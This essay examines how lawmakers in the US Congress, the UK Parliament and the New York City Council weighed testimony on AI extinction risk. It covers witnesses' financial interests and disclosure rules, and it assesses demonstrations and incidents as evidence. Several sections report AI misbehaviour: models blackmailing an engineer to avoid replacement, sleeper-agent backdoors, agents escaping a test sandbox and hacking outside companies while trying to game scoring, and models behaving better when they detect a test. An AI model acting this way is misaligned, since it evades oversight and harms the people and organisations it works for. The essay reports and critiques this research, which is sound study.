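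Skeptics see companies' extinction warnings as a sales pitch, because a machine that could end the world must be powerful, and power attracts investors and engineers. The warnings can also be a bid for rules that shut out rivals, because a large company can afford the lawyers and tests that a license requires and a start-up often cannot. When Senator Peter Welch of Vermont asked in May 2023 what could go wrong with a new AI agency, Marcus named this danger, calling it regulatory capture, which usually means that companies end up steering the agency that is supposed to control them. He said Congress would appear to be acting, while the burden would just "keep out the little players".

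Under the odds formula, how far an executive's warning should move a senator depends on whether warnings hurt or help the company. The senator in this example starts with a 10% chance that superintelligence would escape control. If warnings hurt the company, an executive might give one 30% of the time if the claim were true and 5% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 0.3 / 0.05 = 6, which moves the odds from 1:9 to 6:9, or a 40% chance. If warnings help the company, the executive might give one 60% of the time if the claim were true and 50% of the time if it were false. The ratio is then 1.2, and the senator should move from 10% to about 12%. These percentages are only illustrative, but the executive might use exactly the same words in both cases.

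A senator can get some idea of the cost to the company from what its executive asks Congress to do. In May 2023 Altman asked for an agency that would license models above some threshold of computing power or, preferably, of dangerous ability. He agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina that the agency should be able to revoke licenses. He wanted to exempt start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects below the threshold, and he told Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. These requests are evidence against a plan to hurt small competitors. But OpenAI had most reason to fear the companies just behind it, which would soon have needed licenses too, and a government license might also have reassured its customers.

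Altman was less keen on a pause in training, which had a more obvious downside for OpenAI. When Hawley asked the witnesses about an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems like GPT-5, the next model in OpenAI's series, Altman said that audits and safety standards mattered more than a "calendar clock pause". He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, so by his own account the pause would have caused little delay.

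A blunter objection to executives who warn about AI is that they would stop building it if they believed their own warnings. The usual reply is that somebody else would build it anyway. Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey told the May 2023 hearing that nobody was pausing and that "This thing is a race". In September 2024, the former Meta employee David Evan Harris gave senators an example from social media (transcript in Hendrix 2024). Facebook decided in 2018 to show people fewer viral videos, and it lost viewers to TikTok. An executive may therefore sincerely believe both that AI is deadly and that it is safer if his company builds it than if a rival does. The second belief is suspect because it is very profitable, but it may still be true.

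### What senators asked about money in 2023

Durbin told the May 2023 hearing that he couldn't recall large corporations coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", and he summed up the AI companies' message as "stop me before I innovate again". He contrasted this with the early internet, when Congress passed Section 230, a law that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

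His surprise makes sense if asking for regulation always goes against a company's interest, but the companies wanted different rules. When Graham asked whether AI needed its own agency, Altman was enthusiastic, while Montgomery preferred to build on existing authorities. Graham said he didn't understand how she could say that about "the most transformative technology maybe ever". The transcript therefore shows senators favoring the company that asked for more regulation and criticizing the one that asked for less. Altman's position would have helped him win over the senators whether or not he believed in it.

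Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the most direct question about money, which was whether Altman made a lot of it. Kennedy had asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology "to kill all of us", and to name two or three reforms in plain English. Altman proposed a licensing agency, tests for dangerous abilities and independent audits. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman said he loved his current job, and Kennedy then asked about his pay.

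Altman told Kennedy, "I have no equity in OpenAI," and said he was paid enough for health insurance. Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent. Altman said he did the work because he loved it.

The answer removed the easiest reason to discount Altman's testimony, but a chief executive can benefit greatly from a company's growth without owning part of it. He gains influence and fame, and other companies he has invested in may become more valuable. Nobody on the committee asked about Altman's other investments. Booker asked about OpenAI's unusual structure, a non-profit that had capped its investors' returns, and called Altman "a bit of a unicorn". Booker later said that he found Altman's values compelling, partly because of their private conversations.

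Marcus gave the senators a reason to doubt that OpenAI's structure would hold. He said the company had promised to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", but seven years later was largely beholden to Microsoft, its biggest backer. He also vouched for Altman, telling the committee that Altman's sincerity about his fears was apparent in person in a way that television didn't communicate. Because Marcus was a critic of the company, this is unusually good evidence that Altman was sincere. It is much weaker evidence that the fears were correct, and it doesn't show that OpenAI would put them ahead of revenue.

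Blumenthal ended the hearing with a similar compliment. He said many industries tell Congress that they favor rules and then object to every rule on offer, but he sensed in these witnesses a willingness that was "genuine and authentic". Sixteen months later, at the September 2024 hearing, he made nearly the same complaint about the AI companies, saying that big tech companies always favored regulation, "just not that regulation", and that the lesson of social media was not to trust them.

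Hawley's questions to Amodei in July 2023 were more pointed. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he asked how much of Anthropic Google owned. Amodei did not remember exactly and guessed "low double digits". Hawley read out press reports of a $300 million investment and a stake of at least 10%, which Amodei called broadly correct. Amodei said that Google controlled no board seats and that the relationship was mainly about hardware, because Anthropic needed chips and the investment came with a commitment to spend on cloud computing. Hawley asked why nobody had publicized the deal when it happened, and whether Google planned to build Anthropic's chatbot into its search engine. Amodei said he could not speak for Google, but that the chatbot was not being built into the search engine at the time.

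Hawley did not use any of this to argue that Amodei's warnings were false. He worried that persuasive AI combined with Google's search business would manipulate consumers and voters, and that a handful of companies would control the technology. In his opening statement he had already called a world run by one, two or three AI corporations "the true nightmare". He saw the companies' money as a danger in itself, whether or not AI might kill everyone.

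At the same hearing, senators heard nearly the same request from Bengio, who had no financial stake, and Amodei, who had one. Blumenthal asked about models that companies release openly, so that anyone can copy and modify them. Bengio, who had suggested earlier that governments stop further releases of large pretrained models, said that open release of dangerous systems opened the door to "all the bad actors". Amodei said he strongly shared Bengio's view, though he thought the risks of the open models released so far were fairly limited and was mainly concerned about where things were going.

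Anthropic sells access to closed models, so limits on open models would weaken some of its competitors. A senator who had heard only Amodei could reasonably have wondered whether he was protecting his business. Bengio had no such business, and he told the committee that he had been "a staunch advocate of open source" for his whole scientific career, so he was arguing against a cause he had long supported. His agreement makes Amodei's motives matter less but doesn't prove they were pure, because it means only that the case for limits doesn't rest on Amodei's word alone.

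### Altman changes his request

In May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead in the technology. Two years earlier he had asked senators to create an agency that would license such systems. Since then, a new administration had taken office that wanted to speed up AI development. Altman had also moved closer to the position of the committee's chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, who opposed prior approval.

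Altman may have changed his mind honestly. He could still have thought that AI might kill everyone while concluding that licensing would hand the lead to China, a risk he had raised with Welch in 2023 when he warned about a badly designed agency. But Durbin had been impressed because asking for regulation seemed to go against Altman's interests, and Altman withdrew the request when Congress was no longer keen on it. This suggests that the original request went against his interests less than it seemed, and that it deserved a likelihood ratio closer to 1.2 than to 6. His reversal is not evidence that the danger is small.

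By the autumn of 2026 Altman was warning of the danger again. Days after the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon publicly resigned that September, Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSAT, a Texas television station. Later that month the three men and other executives signed an agreement with President Trump that relied mostly on voluntary measures. A legislator who judged the danger by executives' public positions would have had to revise her opinion several times in three years, even though the arguments about whether anyone can control a superintelligent system had changed much less.

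### Whether the companies can police themselves

Financial interest is a better guide to whether companies will behave well voluntarily. In July 2023, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked Russell whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, and he said "No". In December 2025, Baroness Lawrence of Clarendon asked the British witnesses whether big tech could "be trusted to self-regulate and respect human rights".

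Mollick and Yampolskiy disagreed about superintelligence, but both answered no, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Mollick thought most people in the industry wanted to do good. But he said the companies existed to grow and make money, and even well-meaning ones could not foresee how such a general technology would affect every part of society. Yampolskiy said the situation was worse. He said the companies' leaders could not control what they were building even if everyone trusted them completely, and no company had published even a rigorous blog post explaining how it would control an advanced superintelligence. Baroness Lawrence replied, "That is scary stuff."

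If Yampolskiy is right, the executives' motives hardly matter because even well-intentioned executives could not build a superintelligent system safely, but if Mollick is right, both their motives and the law matter a lot. A committee could use the two professors' answers of "no" as a reason to regulate, but it would still have to decide between them on extinction. Yampolskiy even saw hope in the executives' self-interest. He told members that a person trying to make lots of money does not achieve this by killing himself along with everyone else, and that companies could make billions or trillions from narrow AI tools built for specific problems.

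Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts based her case against Jensen Huang mainly on his self-interest. Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. Warren had invited him to a Banking Committee hearing on June 11, 2026, and he declined. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026), she told the hearing that Nvidia had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration, that Huang had made a big donation toward the president's ballroom, and that he wanted to sell advanced chips to China. Huang had claimed that there was no evidence that anyone had diverted Nvidia's chips and that the Chinese military did not want them. "But he will not show up here to repeat those claims under oath," Warren said.

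As her remark about the oath suggests, swearing in witnesses can make testimony more reliable. Lying under oath is a crime, which gives a speaker who would profit from a false statement a reason not to make it. This works for claims that investigators can check, such as where chips have gone, but poorly for forecasts, because a witness who says that superintelligence will be safe, or deadly, commits perjury only if he doesn't believe it.

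Huang testified before the committee in December 2026 about national security. Warren said afterward that Huang's actions showed "exactly why he cannot be trusted", and that Congress therefore had to pass laws. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that she called him typical of "many of the tech giant CEOs" who might go on opposing meaningful regulation. Both hearings dealt with the risk that chips would reach China. If Warren is right about Huang, senators have a good reason to check Nvidia's statements about its exports and a weaker reason to doubt other executives. Neither reason helps establish whether AI could cause human extinction, since a company might mislead Congress about chips even if superintelligence were easy to control.

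### Former insiders

Former insiders seemed to avoid this problem, because they knew the companies but no longer drew a salary from them. Blumenthal and Hawley based their September 2024 hearing, "Insiders' Perspectives", on this idea. Blumenthal introduced the four witnesses as "experts of conscience and conviction" who had seen firsthand how the companies dealt with safety, and praised their courage in coming forward. After noting the executives' financial interests, Hawley said these witnesses did not have "quite the vested interest in painting that rosy picture".

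Hawley was right that a person without shares in OpenAI has less reason to exaggerate the benefits of its products. But such a person may have other reasons to exaggerate the dangers, such as a quarrel with a former employer or a new career that depends on public concern. Hawley also remembered the executives selectively. Altman had brought him good news in May 2023 but had also warned that the technology could go "quite wrong", as Blumenthal pointed out a few minutes before Hawley spoke.

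The insiders were most useful on what the companies had done. Blumenthal asked Toner why she had written in her testimony that internal guardrails are fragile "when money is on the line". She said that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint safety board to approve new releases, and that Microsoft had launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. She also said that OpenAI had launched a voice assistant the day before a Google event that might have upstaged it, and that people inside the company had said they were unable to do the safety work OpenAI had promised. Saunders testified that for long periods he or hundreds of other employees could have got past OpenAI's controls and stolen its most advanced models. He also said that the team meant to work out how to control superhuman systems no longer existed.

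Committees could check statements like these by asking OpenAI for records, but they could not check Saunders's estimate that somebody might build AI as capable as a person in as little as three years. His three years at OpenAI probably gave him a better sense than most people of how fast the research was moving, but colleagues with the same experience disagreed. Toner said that people inside the companies put human-level AI anywhere from one to twenty years away.

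Hawley also read Toner a claim that Altman had made under oath, that OpenAI made significant efforts to build safety into its systems at every level, with extensive testing and independent audits before each release. He asked whether this was accurate in her experience. Toner had been on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days and she left. She had also said publicly that he had given the board inaccurate information. Even so, she answered that it was "possible to characterize the company's activities accurately that way", and that the real questions were how much was enough and who decided.

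This testimony went slightly against her interest, since her history with Altman would have pushed her the other way, and it makes her other criticisms more believable. When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, she said it depended on how rapidly its research progressed, and that she would be somewhat less concerned if the company's most aggressive predictions were wrong.

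### New York, October 2026

The sharpest confrontation between former insiders and current staff took place outside Congress, at a New York City Council hearing on October 5, 2026. It followed a summer in which AI systems broke into outside companies' computers. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* lists who came. Coxon, formerly of Anthropic, testified in person, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, joined remotely. The companies sent Morgan Dwyer, head of policy development and operations at OpenAI; Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities; Shane Cahill, an AI policy director at Meta; and Alice Friend, an AI policy executive at Google.

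OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to take part only after the office of Julie Menin, the council's speaker, warned that she could subpoena them. SpaceX's AI unit did not come, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce a subpoena against it. These companies were no longer asking for regulation, at least not from New York. They may have been reluctant only because a company facing many legislatures can't send people to all of them. Still, council members were questioning company officials who had not volunteered, most of whom worked on policy.

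According to Kevin Dugan of the *Wall Street Journal*, Coxon told the council that it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to AI", that this could end in extinction, and that the companies were "being extremely reckless". Turner said that the country was building its own adversary at home. The officials answered that their products were already improving people's lives and that their companies took safety very seriously.

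They did not call the danger imaginary. When Menin pressed them for the probability of a catastrophe, Dwyer declined to give one but said even a 1% chance was unacceptable. According to KSAT, she added that companies should not train models unless they could make "an extremely strong case" that the models would stay under human control. Coxon had told the same hearing, "We do not know how to control any AI system yet." If both were right, OpenAI should have stopped training its most advanced models.

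The two sides disagreed about whether the companies were meeting a standard that an OpenAI official had just endorsed, so a council member did not have to choose between people who believed in extinction risk and people who didn't. Financial interest is a strong cue on whether the companies were meeting that standard, because they lose money every week that they do not train. Menin drew that conclusion before hearing from any of them, saying in her opening remarks that the idea of AI regulating itself "defies all reason".

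Menin also asked about a report in the *Journal* that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue AI agents. Dwyer said she had not been involved in the decision and did not know whether that was the reason, but that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation. Even if her answer was honest, it had little value because she did not know the facts. By sending her, OpenAI could appear before the council without having anyone who knew the facts answer questions.

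### The critics' own interests

Companies and their allies could fairly reply that former employees and campaigners have interests too. Coxon was a little-known engineer until his resignation posts caught worldwide attention, according to KSAT. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development. Before she joined Georgetown, Toner worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the research on AI risk and gave her Georgetown center its founding grant. When Harris told senators that voluntary self-regulation was a myth, two California bills he had helped write on deepfakes and elections were waiting for the governor's signature.

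Mitchell complicated the insider label most. She was billed at the hearing as a former Google researcher, but at the time she worked for Hugging Face, an AI company that hosts openly shared models. Rules on open models could help or ruin such a company. She appeared in a personal capacity, and Blumenthal disclosed her job when he introduced her, as she did in her statement. She still belongs in the top row of the table at the start of this section, along with Amodei.

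Professors who have never worked for an AI company can also gain financially from alarm about AI. Bengio told Klobuchar in July 2023 that many academic researchers have no commercial ties and a reputation to protect, which he thought made them "a very good yardstick", though not a perfect one. At the same hearing he asked governments to spend as much on making AI safe as the world spends on making it more capable. Researchers like him would do that work, and universities would compete for the money.

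The sums are very different, however. Russell told the senators that start-ups trying to build human-level AI were receiving roughly $10 billion a month, about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of American university science. If money biases judgment in proportion to the amount, it should bias the companies far more. A machine learning expert could also usually earn more by joining a company than by criticizing one.

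It also matters whether a witness formed a view before or after taking a job. Someone who came to fear AI and then joined a charity whose staff share that fear did not get the belief from the salary. But the job may make it harder for him to change his mind, since he would risk his income and many of his friendships. This applies to employees on both sides. A committee could ask witnesses when they reached their view and what they were doing at the time.

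Leaving an AI company can be a kind of testimony against interest, because these companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become theirs to keep, only after they have stayed for a set time. According to one press report, Coxon left Anthropic before his shares had vested, but none of the three news accounts of the New York hearing confirms it. If the report is true, quitting cost him money, which is good evidence that he meant what he said. In a better-known case, Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares he had already earned. OpenAI dropped the threat to his shares after it became public.

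Giving up a fortune shows that a person is sincere, and most people will find it more convincing than Altman's salary. But sincere people are often wrong, which also limits Marcus's remark about Altman. The most frightened employees are also the most likely to quit and ask to testify. Thousands of colleagues who saw the same research and stayed never appear before a committee, except through a policy official. Three frightened former employees at a hearing are therefore weaker evidence than three frightened employees picked at random.

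One of Menin's own bills would make this cue harder to interpret. Whistleblowers who reported violations by AI companies would receive a share of any fines the city recovered. The reward could bring out facts that staff are now afraid to report, which would probably justify it. But an insider who could collect part of a fine would have a financial interest in the accusation, so Hawley's reason for trusting the 2024 witnesses would no longer apply.

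Lawmakers directed most of their questions about money at the companies. In May 2023 no senator asked Marcus whether he still had money in AI, though he had introduced himself as a founder of AI companies. That July, Hawley questioned Amodei about his investors but did not ask Bengio or Russell, on the same panel, who funded their institutes. Press accounts of the New York hearing describe tense exchanges with company officials and report no questions about the former employees' funding, though they leave out much of a day scheduled for fourteen panels. Executives have far more at stake, so it makes sense to ask them first, but a legislator who asks only them can treat everyone on the other side as disinterested.

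### What disclosure rules require

The US House of Representatives routinely asks witnesses some of these questions under a rule often called Truth in Testimony. Nongovernmental witnesses must submit a résumé with their written testimony. They must also list any federal grants or contracts, and any contracts, grants or payments from foreign governments, that they or the organization they represent received in the past 36 months and that relate to the hearing's subject. Since 2021, they have also had to disclose whether they are a director, officer or adviser of an organization with an interest in the subject.

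The rule mainly covers government money, which is a small part of what might bias a witness on AI. It doesn't require witnesses to disclose what shares they own, what those shares are worth, or who donates to their charity. When Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, testified to the House China committee in June 2025, he would have had to disclose his position and the company's relevant federal contracts, but not the value of his stake. A researcher at a charity that depends on a single wealthy donor could omit the donor's name. The Senate, where most of the American hearings in which witnesses discussed extinction took place, has no equivalent rule for all its committees. Kennedy had to ask Altman to find out whether he owned shares.

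Members of both Houses of the UK Parliament must register their financial interests and declare relevant ones when they take part in debates and committees. No public register covers witnesses, although a committee can ask them to declare their interests. Lord Alton did not mention any paid work for companies or campaigns when he introduced Mollick and Yampolskiy, though both may have had nothing to declare.

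Disclosure forms also miss interests that involve no payment. Lord Fairfax publicly thanked ControlAI for its help with his speech, and other peers could learn more from that about where his arguments came from than from a list of his shares. The *Wall Street Journal* also disclosed, at the end of its report on the New York hearing, that its owner has a licensing deal with OpenAI and supplies content to Google. A legislator can get similar information in less than a minute by asking a witness who pays them and whether they would be better off if the committee did what they recommend. Amodei would have had to answer yes to the second question if asked about limits on open models, and Bengio if asked about money for safety research.

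## Demonstrations and real incidents

A legislator who distrusts the motives of everyone on a panel can still ask what AI systems have done. Legislators could check some of this evidence themselves, but most of it came from companies describing their own tests or accidents, so legislators had to trust those accounts.

### The cloned voice

Software trained on Blumenthal's floor speeches cloned his voice for the May 2023 hearing. According to Hendrix, Blumenthal asked ChatGPT why it had picked the themes of the speech it wrote for him. It answered that he had a strong record on consumer protection and civil rights, and he called "this apparent reasoning" "pretty impressive". He said he kept thinking that ChatGPT might instead have endorsed Ukraine's surrender or Vladimir Putin's leadership.

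That was a reasonable conclusion. Software that can fake one speech can fake another, and people can see what this means for elections without technical training. At the July hearing, Klobuchar asked about fake videos of presidential candidates and about criminals who copy a granddaughter's voice to get money from her grandmother. The voice clone is strong evidence that both are possible.

By July, however, Blumenthal was linking the clone to a different fear, that AI would escape human control. He recalled that the clone had "mesmerized and deeply frightened a lot of people", and said that the fears he heard in Connecticut "were supported by that kind of voice impersonation". He said people were riveted by "the science fiction image of an intelligence device out of control", copying itself and perhaps creating diseases. The clone had done nothing like that. People chose the subject, ran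 the software and played the recording. The recording may have made the fear more vivid, but a program that does what its user asks is no evidence that a later one will refuse.

Mollick gave the British committee a better reason for showing lawmakers such demonstrations. He repeated a remark that the best way to show people the future of AI is to show them what it can do today, "because they have no idea". ChatGPT was less than six months old in May 2023, and some of the senators had probably never used it. People who underestimate current systems will also tend to think that dangerous ones are further off than they are. A demonstration can correct that part of their view of extinction risk, even if it has no bearing on the rest.

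### Anthropic's biology tests

In July 2023 Amodei told senators about a test they could not see. Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether AI could help people misuse biology. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks, which helps keep people safe. According to Hendrix's transcript, the company had found that existing AI tools could fill in some of these steps, though "incompletely and unreliably".

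Amodei then extended the trend, saying there was a "substantial risk" that in two to three years AI would be able to fill in all the missing pieces, which would allow many more people to carry out large-scale attacks. Near the end of the hearing he named 2025 and 2026, with some chance of 2024.

The finding was a measurement, and the committee could have asked for the results. The projection assumed that AI would keep improving at about the same pace and that attackers were held back mainly by missing knowledge, though they also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. No senator asked how many steps the tools had filled in, how often they were wrong, or how a person with only a search engine would have done. That last comparison would show how much AI had added. Amodei said that Anthropic had briefed a number of government officials, "all of whom found the results disquieting", but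 this did not tell the senators what the results were. He could have answered these questions without reading out the details of a weapons study in public, which would have been unwise.

Blumenthal took the testimony as a warning about machines acting alone. He said superhuman AI made him think of a system that could "on its own" develop a pandemic virus, decide that Joe Biden should not be president, or contaminate Washington's water supply, and he told the witnesses they had described such things. But Amodei's biological warning was about people using AI to make weapons. In his reply, Amodei separated the two risks, putting the biological one two to three years away and the one from "truly autonomous models" somewhat later, but so gently that a listener could easily have missed the correction. The difference matters because the biology tests are evidence of how much a system can help a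 malicious person, not whether it would disobey anyone.

Blumenthal later asked a more useful question, about who had done the testing. He thought Amodei had once told him about a company that used graduate students as testers, and he asked whether the law should require qualified testers. Amodei agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise. He declined to criticize any company and added that a test that seems reliable can later prove unreliable.

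Hawley was more interested in Amodei's first recommendation, securing the AI supply chain. He asked where most of the chips came from and what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to AI production. Amodei said the frightening applications he had forecast might be two to three years away, while moving chip factories to the United States would probably take five to seven. The senators accepted the two-to-three-year forecast as a deadline without examining it.

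### The blackmail test

By 2025 legislators were hearing about tests in which models worked against the people in charge of them. Anthropic described the best-known example in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Testers told the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it invented emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. They also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

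Anthropic designed the test to leave the model only two options, accepting its replacement or blackmailing the engineer. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that its successor shared its values and was more capable. When given other options, it tended to use milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. *Agentic Misalignment*, a larger study that Anthropic published in June 2025, tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios at a simulated company. In the main blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%. Anthropic said it had seen no such behavior in real use.

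Representative Dunn raised the blackmail finding at the House China committee's hearing days later. According to thezvi, he asked whether he should worry about an AI using his bank information against him. Clark, who had already mentioned the finding in his opening statement, said no, because Anthropic publishes such research. thezvi objects that this doesn't explain why nobody should worry. Publishing a bad result is good evidence that a company is candid, but it doesn't make the result less worrying.

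Dunn also asked about sleeper agents. In a 2024 study, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe computer code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Clark said that testing a model for something like this would probably take about a month. Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better, but thank you for your answer."

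Bank details were a sensible way to make the test concrete, but neither the test nor Clark could tell him how much danger he was in. The rate of 84% applies inside a scenario that its authors built to produce blackmail. The chance that a real system would blackmail somebody is

P(blackmail) = P(such a situation arises) × P(blackmail, given the situation),

and the test estimates only the last term. If such a situation arose once in every million uses, a rate of 84% would mean less than one attempt per million uses. That sounds negligible, but at 100 million uses a day it would be 84 attempts a day. Both of those usage figures are invented, and nobody at the hearing had real ones.

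In December 2025 Yampolskiy told Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights that tests had already caught AI systems lying, attempting to escape and resorting to blackmail. He said that companies typically "staple that report" to the model and release it anyway. Lord Alton repeated Baroness Lawrence's phrase "scary stuff", then asked whether any country had made a good start on regulation. Yampolskiy did not describe the test conditions, and nobody asked which tests he meant or how the researchers had set them up.

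Yampolskiy was arguing that companies cannot control their own products, a narrower point than his wording suggests. The artificial setting matters less for that argument, because a company that could reliably prevent blackmail would prevent it in a simulation too. A member who concluded that AI systems were already blackmailing people would have misunderstood the evidence, but Yampolskiy did little to prevent that misunderstanding.

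### The break-ins of 2026

Hugging Face, which employed Margaret Mitchell when she testified in 2024, announced on July 16, 2026 that an outsider had broken into its systems, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. It had been testing the hacking ability of hundreds of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The test was not supposed to involve the internet, but the agents got out through a previously unknown security flaw, and no one noticed for days. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, concluded in August that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored. Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said that its models had broken into three outside organizations during tests that the company had set up incorrectly.

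Nineteen House Democrats wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson on August 10 to demand open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). They called the incidents serious in themselves and said they might be "the canary in the coal mine warning of much more serious problems". Congress had to act, they wrote, before such an incident led to "a much larger catastrophe". They didn't mention extinction, but gave hospitals and banks as examples of what might fail and then turned to the threat to jobs.

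Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman on September 9 with more detail. He described agents that had set up their own message board, looked for ways to cheat on tests and planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys. Researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts by agents on an abandoned German website. Citing the *New York Times*, he complained that OpenAI had given two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, data on only one week of the operation. He also noted that OpenAI had admitted its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was "less monitorable". He wrote that all of this showed the need for mandatory independent audits like those his bill would require.

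Blumenthal's letter doesn't mention extinction either, although he had raised it at hearings since 2023. But according to NHPR's *CT leaders demand answers from OpenAI over rogue AI agents* (2026), he said, "It sounds like science fiction, but it's real," and called it "an imminent present threat" to public safety. In July 2023 he had described the idea of AI models spreading like a virus as "science fiction".

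Hawley explicitly connected the break-in to extinction, telling Altman that his subcommittee would investigate it "along with growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products", according to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he cited three Anthropic researchers who had said that week that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. Evan Hubinger, who led the sleeper-agent study, was among those who had said this publicly. The researchers were predicting something far worse than a hack, and most of what they were predicting hadn't happened, so citing the two together makes their warning seem more confirmed than it was.

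Other politicians drew different lessons. Representative Andy Ogles of Tennessee, who chairs a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, worried that attackers can overcome safeguards, and that safeguards can also stop a company's defenders from using AI to investigate a break-in (Ogles, 2026). Rep. Lieu's office argued for a way to shut systems down in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). Scott Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois called the incident "a warning shot" and asked the companies to agree on a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). After OpenAI answered his first questions, Casar (2026) blamed "significant security errors" by the company and its software suppliers, including a badly built test environment.

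Hawley also held a hearing titled "Rogue AI" on September 30, where he argued that AI developers should face the same liability as makers of other faulty products. Chris Painter, president of METR, testified that agents work so fast, and in such numbers, that people often cannot supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Painter asked for more public reporting of such incidents, and several senators supported him.

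Hawley had said in July 2023 that letting Americans sue AI companies was the "absolutely critical foundation" for regulation, and Blumenthal had asked for independent testing at the same hearing. The break-in gave each of them a good example for a policy he already wanted. Both policies would be worth considering even if AI could never cause extinction, because hacked companies need compensation and auditors might catch the next break-in earlier.

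### Lofgren's standard of evidence

Two years before the break-ins, Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, opposed SB 1047, Wiener's bill on the most powerful AI models. She wrote to him that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks", which she listed as misinformation, discrimination, non-consensual deepfakes, environmental impacts and the displacement of workers (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and ample evidence that AI was already spreading misinformation and discriminating against people.

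Governor Gavin Newsom used a standard similar to Lofgren's when he vetoed the bill that September. He wrote that any California approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", though he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve (California Governor's Office, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). Lofgren praised the veto and repeated that a framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024).

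Wiener defended the bill by denying that it was about extinction. In his reply to Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) wrote that it addressed "severe and very tangible risks", such as AI that helps people create new pathogens or shut down the electric grid, and he cited Amodei's 2023 testimony among his evidence. "Tangible" was a generous word for the pathogen risk, which still rested largely on what experts expected models to be able to do soon. But Lofgren's list also relied partly on forecasts, which in 2024 made up most of the case for large-scale job losses.

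Lofgren's strongest objection was that developers had no standard tests for determining with confidence whether a model could cause the harms in the bill. "The science surrounding AI safety is still in its infancy," she wrote. Amodei had told senators a year earlier that the science of testing and auditing AI was "in its infancy". He concluded that Congress should fund better tests and require them, while Lofgren concluded that California should wait. Wiener answered that a legislature that waits for completely clear standards will never pass anything.

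The events of 2026 met part of Lofgren's standard, because the possibility of AI agents breaking into a company without permission is no longer hypothetical. Those events also weaken one of her practical objections. She had written that kill switches "sound good in theory" but would ruin the businesses that people build on AI models, though Wiener pointed out that the bill required them only for models still in the developer's possession. Russell had asked senators in July 2023 for a kill switch that would have to activate "if systems break into other computers or replicate themselves", and by 2026 systems had broken into other computers.

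### Staged tests and waiting for proof

Some skeptics call the laboratory tests staged, and in a sense they are right, because Anthropic wrote the emails and closed off the milder options. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute made a careful version of this objection in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which enthusiastic researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. They argued that AI studies often lack proper controls and describe models as though they had human motives.

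Artificial conditions alone do not discredit a test, however. Carmakers learn a lot from crashing cars into walls because real cars hit solid objects too. The value of an AI test depends on how closely its scenario resembles the way people use AI. Giving a model access to a company's email is realistic, but giving it exactly one way to avoid replacement is much less so. Anthropic's larger study also suggests that a model could look safer in a laboratory than it is if it behaves better when it appears to detect a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real and about 7% of the runs in which it stated that it was in a test.

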